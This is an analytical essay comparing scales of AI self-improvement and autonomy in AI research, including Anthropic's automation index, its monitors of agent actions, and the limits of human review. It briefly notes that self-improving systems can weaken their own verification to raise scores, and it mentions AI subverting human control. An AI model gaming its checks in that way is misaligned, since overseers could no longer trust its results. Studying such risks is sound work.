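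*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) ranks changes by how far into the system they reach. Choosing a stored skill lasts for one session and carries low risk. Writing new skills into a library is medium risk, editing the agent's own standing instructions is high risk, and changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or the agent's architecture is permanent and very risky. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) similarly orders three levels by how permanent a change is and how much computing it needs. At the lowest level, an agent records a lesson from a failure and looks it up when it meets a similar task.

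The two kinds of depth can rank the same system differently. A system that retrains its weights every night with a recipe that never changes is at the risky end of the *Hitchhiker's Guide* ranking, but it only repeats the same kind of improvement. Another system might edit one line in the instructions that decide which failures it trains on, a change that is easy to make and reverse but affects every later round. The ranking by component helps in judging how hard a mistake would be to undo, while Duan and colleagues' top level concerns whether improvement feeds back into itself.

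*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on reusable skills for robots and other embodied agents, shows that a system can move up Duan and colleagues' scale without changing its weights. Its loop improves an external artifact while the model stays frozen. The paper places the loop at the first three levels and does not claim the fifth.

### Structural and effective L5

A system can rewrite its improvement mechanism and make it worse. Duan and colleagues therefore distinguish two forms of their top level, L5, as Lu (2026) recounts in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*. A system has structural L5 if it changed its improvement mechanism and its successors inherited the change. Effective L5 also requires evidence that the successors are better when compared with equal budgets and assessed independently. It is still unknown whether such gains accumulate over many generations.

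A fair comparison of training procedures needs the same starting point as well as the same budget. Suppose a robot picks up 60% of the parcels it is given. It practises 500 times with its original training procedure and reaches 70%. It then rewrites the procedure, practises another 500 times and reaches 78%. The new procedure started with a better robot, and the original procedure might also have reached 78% from there. A fair test would give the new procedure 500 attempts starting from the 60% robot. If the robot then reaches 75%, the rewrite was worth five percentage points.

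*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) writes this condition as

$$J(P'(L_0)) > J(P(L_0))$$

where $L_0$ is the common starting learner, $P$ and $P'$ are the old and new procedures, and $J$ scores what each produces with matched resources. The paper also grades how well a result supports a claim of recursion. In a "mechanism only" result, the machinery could change the improver. An uncontrolled result is consistent with a benefit, but nobody ran the comparison that would isolate it. A controlled result tests what the change contributed, using matched learners and budgets. The lowest of these grades asks for less than structural L5 does, since a mechanism that could be changed may never have been.

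The Darwin Gödel Machine meets the structural condition, at least partly. Its agents inherited rewritten code and used it to rewrite the next generation, though people fixed the random method for choosing parents. There is also some evidence of effective L5, because the loop scored higher when the improved agents made the modifications than when the original agent made them all. But those scores came from the same tests that guided the loop, so the assessment wasn't independent. A cleaner experiment would give an early agent and a late one the same starting agent to improve, with the same number of attempts, and score the results on tasks that neither had seen.

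Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes A-Evolve-Training, an AI system assigned to improve a 30-billion-parameter language model. Over four rounds, it tried different training techniques, used the results to change its approach to later experiments, and modestly raised the model's score. Changing its approach is a step towards structural L5, but the higher score is weak evidence of effective L5, because four rounds with an unchanged approach might also have raised it.

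Live Science also quotes Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, who calls the idea of AI building better and better AIs by itself "nonsense". He argues that real recursive self-improvement would need a system to enhance its own training and hardware and to test itself exhaustively in the real world. This is a good objection to the title *The Last AI Built by Humans*, but a weaker one to the scale, because an AI could meet the structural condition by rewriting one part of its training procedure while still depending on people for its chips, its electricity and most of its research. L5 therefore needs a statement of how much of the improvement process changed, or readers will assume that it covers all of AI development.

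### Grading the evidence

According to CNA, Duan and colleagues expect progress through their levels to vary by field, with a fairly clear path in software engineering and greater obstacles in robotics. A software agent can restart a failed test, while a robot sees only part of what happened, wears out its hardware and may hurt someone. Two groups of robotics researchers published their own scales in October 2026 and made opposite decisions about people.

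Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, separate the learner from the improver. The learner $x$ is what the robot uses to act, such as its control policy and stored skills. The improver $\varphi$ selects the experience, constructs the feedback, produces updates and decides which to accept. In round $t$, with experience $D_t$,

$$x_{t+1} = U(\varphi_t, x_t, D_t), \qquad \varphi_{t+1} = V(\varphi_t, x_t, D_t)$$

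where $U$ updates the learner and $V$ revises the improver. In ordinary machine learning $\varphi$ never changes, however good $x$ gets. The process becomes recursive when a revised $\varphi$ goes back into $U$ and governs later updates.

Whether something belongs to the learner or the improver depends on its use. A world model (a learned simulation of the robot's surroundings) is part of the learner if the robot plans with it, and part of the improver if it only generates practice data. Han and colleagues therefore don't assign fixed levels to weights, memory or code. Their levels grade the evidence for a claim about a particular system and test:

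| Level | Claim | A robot that grasps parcels |
|---|---|---|
| L0: Task-local adaptation | Feedback changes the current attempt, and a reset discards the change | It slips, tightens its grip and tries again, then forgets |
| L1: Persistent capability gain | Experience produces something the robot keeps and that helps later attempts | It updates its grasping policy from failed attempts and does better the next day |
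| L2: Inherited process revision | The system revises part of its improver, and later updates use the revision | It notices that it has too few examples of slips and changes how it collects data |
| L3: Verified improver gain | The revised improver produces larger gains than the old one from the same starting learner, with matched resources and independent tests | Policies trained with the new data collection beat those trained with the old |

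L2 corresponds roughly to structural L5 and L3 to effective L5. For the L3 comparison, Han and colleagues require both improvers to start with learners that have the same policy, memory and normalisation statistics (the values used to scale inputs). Each improver uses its own update code and parameters, along with any memory it has for improving.

Han and colleagues record human involvement separately from the level, alongside the type of mechanism and the physical setting. They do this partly because the levels measure how much evidence has accumulated for a claim, and a person's presence doesn't make a controlled comparison less convincing. The separation also makes comparisons between simulated and real robots fairer. A simulated robot can practise thousands of times with nobody there, while a real one may need someone to put parcels back or help it recover from a failure. If a single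 score combined autonomy, physical setting and recursion, a simulated system could outrank a real one simply because it needed less help. They also list the independence of the evaluator as a separate descriptor, which is odd because L3 requires independent tests.

### A scale that requires people to be absent

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Improves the Robot?* that robots do more and more tasks on their own, while people still collect the data, diagnose failures and decide which updates to adopt. They call the missing ability "improvement autonomy". Their Level 0 includes robots that adjust only during a task and robots that keep what they learn but depend on people to intervene or label data during improvement. Levels 1 to 5 cover only autonomous improvement.

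Two distinctions produce the next four levels:

| | Gain on the same task | Gain across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The system updates what it uses to act | L1 | L3 |
| The system also updates how it improves | L2 | L4 |

A higher level on this scale therefore doesn't always mean deeper change. An L3 robot doesn't change its improvement procedure, but it ranks above an L2 robot that does, because the L3 robot's gains extend further.

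In "across tasks", a task means a sequence of skills, so lifting a cup from a table and lifting it from the top of a cabinet are the same task. Taking it from a closed cabinet is a different task, because the robot must also open the door. Zhou, Yang and colleagues examined the evaluations of seven existing systems and found that five didn't establish a gain across tasks. Eureka, for instance, writes the reward code that scores a robot's behaviour in training. It did this for 29 tasks, but it optimised the code for each task separately and tested the robot on that same task. ASPIRE showed a gain across tasks by building a library of guidance from short tasks and using it on longer ones that combined the same skills.

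L5 is an L4 system with proof that its improvement is becoming more effective. Each revised procedure has to produce a better system than the previous one did, starting from the same robot and experience and using the same budget. That is harder than Han and colleagues' L3, which a single successful revision could reach. The changes must also rest on physical experience, real or simulated. Zhou, Yang and colleagues conclude that none of the work they surveyed demonstrates L5.

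A robot's verification stage decides which changes to keep. If the robot may also revise that stage, it could raise its scores by making the stage less strict, a problem that the Darwin Gödel Machine ran into. As a safeguard, a separate evaluator judges the revision, using tasks and scoring rules that the robot can't read, train on or alter.

The two robotics scales give different grades when people help. If a person guides a robot's gripper and the robot turns the correction into a skill it reuses, Han and colleagues can grade a lasting gain as L1 and note the help separately, while Zhou, Yang and colleagues would grade the robot as L0 if the gain depended on the correction.

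### Depth of change and absence of people

What an AI may change about itself can vary separately from how closely people supervise it, as two hypothetical parcel-sorting robots show. Robot A rewrites the process it uses to improve itself. It changes how it selects training examples and which tests a new grasping policy must pass, then uses the new version in the next round. An engineer reads and approves every step. Robot B adjusts its grip strength and arm speed overnight, following a procedure that engineers wrote, and keeps the settings that dropped the fewest parcels. No one is present overnight or reviews the settings in the morning.

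| Scale | Robot A: deep change, approval at every step | Robot B: a few settings, nobody present |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Structural L5 | Level 1 |
| Han and colleagues | L2, or L3 if a controlled test shows the new improver is better | L1 |
| Zhou, Yang and colleagues | L0 | L1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Human in the loop | Closed loop |
| Epoch AI, for the task of improving the robot | AL4 at most | AL5 |

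Robot A ranks above Robot B on the scales by Duan and colleagues and by Han and colleagues, and below it on the other three. Zhou, Yang and colleagues' scale is about self-modification, but it puts Robot A at the bottom because the engineer makes the final choice about every update. Robot B doesn't rank higher on every human-share scale. *ZGCM-1* gives L2 to an AI that follows a set procedure and L3 to one that adapts its work while people approve the important decisions, so Robot A would probably rank higher on that scale.

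Robot A's grade on Duan and colleagues' scale also depends on how strictly one reads "control". The robot only proposes changes to the improver, and an engineer who can refuse any of them arguably controls the improver. Engineers may also still choose Robot A's data and handle its adaptation after release, in which case it would fit the description of Level 5 but not those of Levels 3 and 4. A list of what the AI can change would describe such a robot better than a single level.

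A scale of the human share describes who does the work and who would stop a bad change. A scale of depth describes what one round of improvement can alter and whether the next round will work differently because of it. Han and colleagues' levels also describe something narrower, namely what anyone has shown about the improvement.

Either answer can change without the other. If the company dismissed Robot A's engineer, the robot would move to a closed loop on Chen and colleagues' scale but stay where it was on Han and colleagues'. If the company let Robot B rewrite its tuning procedure, the robot would move up in depth, but human involvement would stay the same. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) similarly describes self-improvement along three structural dimensions that "need not increase together".

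Mistakes also have different consequences. If Robot B picks a bad grip strength, it damages parcels until someone notices, and an engineer can restore the old setting. If Robot A adopts a test that is too lenient, every later policy only has to pass that test, and the first few may look fine. The engineer who approves the new test has to predict its effect on policies that don't exist yet, which is much harder than checking whether a grip is too strong.

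## What have the scales shown when applied to real AI development?

In 2026, three groups rated real AI development on scales of how much of the work humans do. Epoch AI rated the tasks on its own list in June. *ZGCM-1* rates the agents that helped build a language model. In September, Anthropic published monthly ratings of its own work, and most of the attention went to the figure that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development.

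### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three things that AI companies could report publicly: how much of their research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the companies allocate their computing power. A prototype, the R&D Automation Index, measures the first of these.

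According to Globaia, which redrew Anthropic's chart, the company sorted its model development into 378 kinds of task, such as designing experiments and repairing failed training runs. Claude models then rated how much of the work Claude had done each month, on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (autonomous). The evidence came from Slack and other internal work records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Unlike a survey, the index therefore doesn't depend on people's memories of their work.

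| 2026 | February | March | April | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the work that Claude led (AL4) | Under 1% | 1% | 3% | 12% | 14% | 22% | 26% |

The share grew by nine points in May and eight in July, but by only two in June. New models or tools might explain the jumps, though some of the unevenness could be noise. Anthropic's chart shows 90% measurement intervals around these shares, which the company hasn't published as numbers. Anthropic plans to publish its metrics regularly, but in November, August was still the latest month in Globaia's account.

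By August, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work. The 26% that Claude led (AL4) made the headlines, but the usual arrangement at Anthropic was AL3, where a person still directs the AI closely and makes the decisions. AL3 accounted for about two-thirds of the work. A year earlier, most of the work had been at AL2, where AI only assists.

Anthropic found no work at AL5, but it may define that level strictly. As Mint describes it, an AI at AL5 could identify a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without a person. Epoch AI rates one task at a time, so an AI that restored every failed training run by itself would be at AL5 for that task on Epoch AI's scale but might not meet this description. A rating for a whole kind of task can also hide exceptions, such as the project in which Claude agents designed every experiment.

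A person's approval separates AL4 from AL5, and Anthropic's figures suggest that people look at only a small part of what its agents do. About 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. An automatic monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 over the month. Globaia reports that people review each blocked action within a week. A second monitor read the agents' transcripts afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for more automated review, of which about 50 reached a person. Staff may still read the finished code or report, so AL4 can be the right grade, but the index doesn't measure how carefully they read it.

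### What AI leads and what people keep

Epoch AI's ratings give a better idea of which tasks AI leads. Globaia counts 62 tasks. AI leads in writing code, generating training data, launching runs and reviewing code. Choosing what to work on, deciding what ships and allocating computing power are at AL1, where AI helps people think but people make the decisions. No task is at AL5. Epoch AI calls these ratings best guesses to start a discussion. They describe how companies usually do the work, not the most that AI could do.

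*ZGCM-1* reports how nine core contributors to a small, fully open language model rated the autonomy of their agents at each stage of its development. They gave higher ratings to running experiments, monitoring and deployment, and found that designing the architecture and the learning algorithms still depended more on human judgment. A single grade for the whole project would have hidden this difference.

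One of the team's architecture experiments shows where judgment was needed. The team tested language models with different mixtures of full layers, which can use the whole text, and local layers, which use only the most recent part and need less computation. Each mixture had the same training budget. The model with three local layers for every full one had the lowest error, 1.92. With five, the error was 1.93, but training ran faster, at 9,566 tokens (word fragments) per second on each processor. The team chose five because it wanted a model that could handle very long documents with little computation. An agent could have launched every run and tabulated the results, but whether the extra speed was worth 0.01 more error depended on what the model was for.

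Data cleaning for the same model gave agents quicker feedback. Software filtered each source of text by rules, a stronger model audited the output, and agents looked for failures and revised the filtering scripts. People made spot checks, and the examples had to pass a final validation on data held back from the process. In this kind of loop, an agent can discover its mistakes without asking anyone. The same is true of most of the tasks Epoch AI rates at AL4, because an agent can see whether its code runs, whereas a decision about what to work on may take months to prove right or wrong.

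Deployment seems to be an exception, since the *ZGCM-1* contributors rated it high while Epoch AI put deciding what to release at AL1. The ratings probably differ because deployment in the *ZGCM-1* rubric covers the mechanics of a release, which an AI could handle after a person had decided to release the model.

### How reliable the ratings are

None of these ratings comes from an independent observer with full access. Epoch AI built its task list by reviewing the literature and brainstorming, and asks AI researchers to correct it. The *ZGCM-1* contributors rated their own workflow. Claude models rated Claude's contribution to Anthropic's work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method across companies.

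It is hard to tell which way self-interest would push Anthropic's index. The company is preparing to list its shares, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and investors may like to hear that Claude does a lot, but regulators may take the same number as a reason to act. The records could also bias the index, since agents leave a written trace of almost everything they do, while a researcher who solves a problem on a walk leaves very little.

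Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with its staff's. The ratings were identical 59% of the time and within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task gave the same rating only 35% of the time, close to the one-third expected if they had picked at random from just three levels.

Claude's better agreement with the staff doesn't necessarily mean that it judged the tasks better than they did. Suppose each staff member gives a task its most common rating 59% of the time and Claude always gives that rating. Claude would then match a staff member 59% of the time. Two staff members would both give the most common rating about 35% of the time (0.59 × 0.59), and would occasionally agree on another one. The published figures are close to this pattern. If this explanation is right, Claude summarises staff opinion well, but the index would include any mistake that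 most of the staff share.

The 97% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the 26% depends on a distinction of one level. Suppose that Claude really led 13% of the work in August and collaborated on 78%. If the rater put a fifth of each group one level off, in the direction of the other, the index would give

$$0.8 \times 13\% + 0.2 \times 78\% = 26\%$$

Every rating would be within one level of the truth, but the headline share would be twice the true figure. The errors don't cancel out because far more work could be rated too high than too low.

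The index's earlier figures suggest that the error is smaller than this. If raters had wrongly promoted a fifth of the AL3 work, they would have reported well over 1% in March, unless less than 5% of the work was at AL3 then. Such a small share seems unlikely, given how much work was at AL3 by August. The rise is probably more reliable than the exact share in any month, provided the raters applied the same standard throughout.

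Asking staff directly also has problems. Anthropic used a staff survey as part of its evidence when it assessed the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published an outside review of that assessment. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites research showing that it is difficult to get calibrated answers to surveys like this one.

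The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported half that with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these informal Slack polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

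Chan and colleagues propose measures that rely less on opinions about how much AI helps. One is the capital share of research spending, meaning the share spent on things like computers rather than on people's work. If AI were replacing researchers, this share should rise, and a company could calculate it from its accounts. The share would also rise if the company bought more computers for training, so an increase isn't enough to establish automation. Another measure is how researchers spend their time. A record showing that they had moved from writing experiments to reviewing them would reveal more about their role than an AL4 rating does. Chan and colleagues also suggest counting incidents in which AI systems subvert human control, which would help show whether approval at AL4 is a real check on the AI.

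Outside access would help with all of these. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several independent organisations work inside the company and monitor metrics such as the index. It also thinks other AI companies could reproduce the index with third-party validation (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Epoch AI suggests classifying the logs of what staff ask AI to do, or surveying researchers about how much AI speeds up each task. The survey would have the same calibration problem as Anthropic's polls, although researchers may find it easier to answer well about a single task than about their whole job.

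### Why a rising share need not double the pace

In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, lists later estimates of at least 1.5 in the September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in that for Haiku 5.5, and about 1.9 from METR in November.

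The November figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speedup to AI.

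Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The benchmarks favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, so they may exaggerate progress on messier work. Outsiders also can't check much of this because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speedup could help others go faster.

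Even the higher estimates are modest beside the index, in which Claude's share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. The two are compatible because speeding up part of a process leaves the rest of the process as slow as before, a principle known as Amdahl's law. If AI leads a share $a$ of the work and does it $x$ times as fast, collaborates on a share $b$ and makes it $y$ times as fast, and leaves the remaining share $c$ unchanged, the overall speedup is

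$$S = \frac{1}{\frac{a}{x} + \frac{b}{y} + c}$$

In Anthropic's August figures, AI led 26% of the work, 64% was collaborative and 10% involved less help. Suppose these shares measure how long the work took before AI, and the steps follow one another. If AI made the work it led ten times as fast and didn't speed up the rest, the whole process would be only 1.3 times as fast. If it also made the collaborative work 1.5 times as fast, the whole would be 1.8 times as fast. These speeds are invented, but they show that most of the gain could come from work at AL3, which the 26% leaves out.

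METR's interviews fit this explanation. According to Infobae, staff said research was advancing mainly through AI assistance, not fully autonomous contributions. The dates fit too, because benchmark scores began rising faster in October 2025, months before Claude led even 1% of the work. AI that assisted or collaborated could have contributed to the speedup by then, but AI-led work could hardly have started it. Lorica reports that METR thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

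Human review is one of the parts that stayed slow. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. Epoch AI rates reviewing code as a task that AI leads. Both can be true, because the human approval that AL4 requires can delay all the work that depends on it even if the AI does most of the reviewing.

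AI also changes which work gets done. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. An index that counted this code would record more AI-led work without much more progress. This is a good reason not to convert the fraction of work done by AI into a speed of progress. The fraction still shows where people are giving up control, so a commenter on the blog went too far in considering it nearly useless as a measure for the same reason.

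Estimates differ on how much more productive staff would have to be for the pace of progress to double. Anthropic estimated that it would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a gain of about 40 times, is very sceptical of it, and guesses about five times instead. A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies around eight. If either of these lower figures is right, staff who really were 12 times as productive in October should have more than doubled the pace. METR's estimate of about a doubling suggests that staff overrate their gains, that doubling the pace takes a larger gain than the lower figures imply, or both.

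It is also unclear whether the speedup will continue to grow. It could have been a single jump that leaves progress at roughly double the old pace, or it could be recursive, with each gain helping to produce the next. Globaia cites forecasters who point out that METR's report can't yet show which. Monthly ratings might help if Anthropic published them beside its benchmark trend. If AI-led work kept growing while the pace stayed flat, the single jump would look more likely.

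METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. But acceleration can become a safety concern before any task reaches AL5. METR's reviewers made this point in May, objecting that Anthropic's argument overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote, as quoted by thezvi, that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against that policy.

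## Should a loop get one level or one for each human function?

The reasons for giving a loop a single level are mostly practical. Lawmakers, customers and journalists can use one number without learning how the loop works. The alternative, an autonomy profile, has a separate grade for each human function. It gives more information, but a company could advertise whichever grade sounded best, and many readers would average the grades anyway.

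One number works for cars because driving systems take over the driver's jobs in a fixed order, so anyone who knows a car is at Level 3 knows which jobs the person still has. If AI took over the six functions of an improvement loop in a fixed order, seven levels, from no functions to all six, would describe every loop exactly. If it can take them over in any order, there are $2^6 = 64$ combinations, and some of them would have to share a level.

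AI companies currently seem to hand over functions in a usual order, since they handed over writing code well before choosing what to work on. But a company doesn't have to follow that order, and some of the tools that Karmaker and colleagues describe already fit none of their levels.

### Ten levels for one decision

Researchers have disagreed about how to grade automation for decades. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied underwater vehicles that people operate from a distance to search for objects and recover them. They described ten levels of automation, which later papers usually cite in a condensed form:

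| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
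| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

The difference between Levels 5 and 6 would matter for a loop that runs over a weekend. At Level 5, a change proposed on Saturday waits until an engineer returns on Monday, while at Level 6 it goes into use that day unless someone is there to stop it. Epoch AI's ratings are much coarser here, because everything from Level 6 upwards would be at or near AL5.

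The ten levels describe who makes a decision and who carries it out, but machines also collect and interpret information. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gives each stage its own level. In a loop, software might run every test, summarise the failures and install the variant an engineer chose. The levels for the four stages would be high, high, low and high. The ten-level scale would put the loop at about Level 2, though the software does nearly all the work.

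Parasuraman and colleagues wanted separate levels because automation changes people's work as well as doing some of it. They would judge a design mainly by its effects on the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill, and then by factors such as the machine's reliability and the risks of a wrong action. For example, an engineer who only reads summaries of failed tests has an easier job but may gradually lose the ability to notice a misleading summary, while a grade for selection would stay the same.

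The four stages divide up a single decision, so they don't correspond to the six functions of a loop, which involve several decisions with all four stages each. For instance, someone who sets an objective has to gather and interpret evidence about what is worth doing. Grading every stage of every function would take 24 numbers, so any profile short enough to read also leaves something out.

### Objections to levels of any kind

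The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the US Department of Defense to abandon levels of autonomy. The board, which gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, pointed out that a system can be at several levels at once, because a person may control some functions while the computer handles others, and that this division changes during a mission. It also thought that levels focused designers on the machine rather than on how people would work with it, which led to brittle designs that needed extra staff.

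That last charge is hard to assess, because the board also blamed the extra staff on the armed forces' rush to put unmanned vehicles into combat before working out how to use them. The board partly defended Sheridan. It saw his levels as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were sharing the work at a given moment, and thought the mistake was to turn them into a roadmap with steps of increasing difficulty for a whole vehicle.

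The Defense Science Board proposed something close to a profile without grades. For each phase of a mission, designers would state what the person does and what the computer does, separately for the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander. AI companies could do the same for a reviewer, a research lead and a release manager. Phases matter in a loop too. In the Anthropic project where Claude agents designed every experiment, people chose the problem before the run and examined the results after it, so a profile made halfway through would miss most of their work.

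The board's report prompted Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, to separate two meanings of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is the ability to do a job without help, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. Because failure would have been expensive, a large team of engineers managed them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. Scales that grade the human share of the work mostly measure self-directedness. A loop with excellent tests and a loop with tests that are easy to cheat would get the same high grade for selection, though only the second is over-trusted.

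Experts also disagree about whether choosing goals is part of autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues mention researchers who make it the defining feature, while Lassiter and Bent put forming objectives under goal-directed behaviour, a separate dimension from autonomy. Anyone who assigns a single level has to decide whether choosing goals counts. A profile lists the objective separately, so readers can decide for themselves.

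Bradshaw and colleagues also object that levels aren't consistently ordinal, meaning that it isn't always clear which of two arrangements is higher. This objection is weaker against a profile, since two ways of doing one job are easier to rank than two mixtures of jobs. An engineer who must approve every variant clearly has more control over selection than one who can only veto. But it's hard to say whether a loop that adopts every change and reports it has taken over more of the selection than one that asks for approval of the riskiest tenth and never reports the rest.

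A more serious problem for profiles is that the functions affect each other. Bradshaw and colleagues warn that giving a machine part of a job changes the work that remains. Suppose a reviewer has 40 hours a week to check 20 changes, which allows two hours for each. The company then lets AI propose the changes, and 400 arrive every week, which leaves six minutes for each. The profile would show a higher grade for proposing and the same grade for selection, even though the reviewer now has far less control over what the loop keeps. A company that published a profile would therefore also need to publish how much time reviewers spend on each change.

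Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, doubt models based on types of automation as well as those based on levels. They agree with the researcher Kaber that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that research should move from artificial experiments to real workplaces. This objection matters little if a profile only records who does each job, but it matters if a regulator treats a low grade for selection as a safeguard, because that assumes reviewers catch bad changes. Only evidence from reviewers working at AI companies could support that assumption.

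### One setting with a profile behind it

A loop could have both a number and a profile. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes a personal AI agent whose owner sees a single setting, the Auto-Index. Each value selects a ready-made profile of ten activities: planning, reading, writing, testing, recovering from errors, installing software, using the network, sending messages, deploying and spending.

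| Setting | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Explains, but changes nothing |
| 1 | Proposes each important step and waits |
| 2 | Inspects and plans alone, but asks before changing anything |
| 3 | Completes authorised work in the owner's workspace |
| 4 | Also takes preapproved actions outside it |
| 5 | Runs queued or recurring work while the owner is away |

The number loses no information here because it is the name of a stored profile, but owners have few profiles to choose from. Even if each of the ten activities were either allowed or forbidden, there would be $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, and the Auto-Index offers only six. An owner who wanted an agent to send messages freely but never install software might find that no setting fits.

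The order of the settings is also questionable. An agent that tidies a folder every night would be at 5, though it could do much less harm than an agent at 4 that acts outside the workspace. Yang keeps permissions separate from the setting, so an owner can't tell from the number what the agent can reach. The agent may also reduce its own autonomy when the risk rises but needs authorisation to go above the owner's limit, so the setting is closer to a maximum than a description of what the agent is doing. Yang's paper is a design without an implementation, so nobody has tested whether owners would understand the number.

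AI companies could similarly agree on a few numbered standard profiles for improvement loops. This would work if most loops matched one of the profiles, but some developers are building systems that allow many different divisions of work. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaRSI-v1, which improves a language model by producing training data from the model's own attempts at tasks, editing the program around the model (such as its instructions, memory and tools), and retraining the model. A scheduler decides which of these comes next and revises how each one proposes changes. A meta agent revises the scheduler's policy, sub-agents work under the scheduler, and "transition adapters" pass results from one step to the next.

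A human expert can take any of these four roles in place of a model, under the same audit. An expert who kept only the scheduling role could have a lot of influence without writing any of the changes, because the order of the steps determines what each later step has to work with. For example, if the model lacked a skill, the expert might have the loop add a tool, collect training data from attempts that use it, train the skill into the model and then remove the tool.

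Suppose a grade of 1 means that a person does the job and 5 means that the machine does it alone. If a person is the scheduler and models fill the other three roles, the average grade is 4. The average is also 4 if the person only passes results between steps, which gives them much less say in where the research goes. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the target model played every role, so the tests don't show what a human scheduler would add. All four grades would have been 5, even though people had chosen the benchmarks, because a profile only shows who holds the functions on its list.

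### Ways to combine the grades

Readers and regulators who want one number from a profile need a rule for combining the grades, and different rules can rank the same loops differently. The two loops below and their grades from 1 to 5 are invented. To keep the example short, it counts evaluation as part of selection.

| Function | Loop A | Loop B |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 1: people set it | 3: people and AI work it out together |
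| Search space | 1: people set the limits | 3: people and AI agree the limits |
| Proposal | 5: AI writes every variant | 3: people and AI write variants together |
| Selection | 5: AI decides what to keep | 2: people decide, with some help |
| Deployment | 1: people release the result | 2: people release it, with some help |

Both sets of grades add up to 13, so both loops average 2.6. Other rules separate them:

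| Rule | Loop A | Loop B | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.6 | 2.6 | Neither |
| Lowest grade | 1 | 2 | B |
| Highest grade | 5 | 3 | A |
| Middle grade (median) | 1 | 3 | B |
| Share of functions at 4 or above | 40% | 0% | A |
| Share of functions at 3 or above | 40% | 60% | B |

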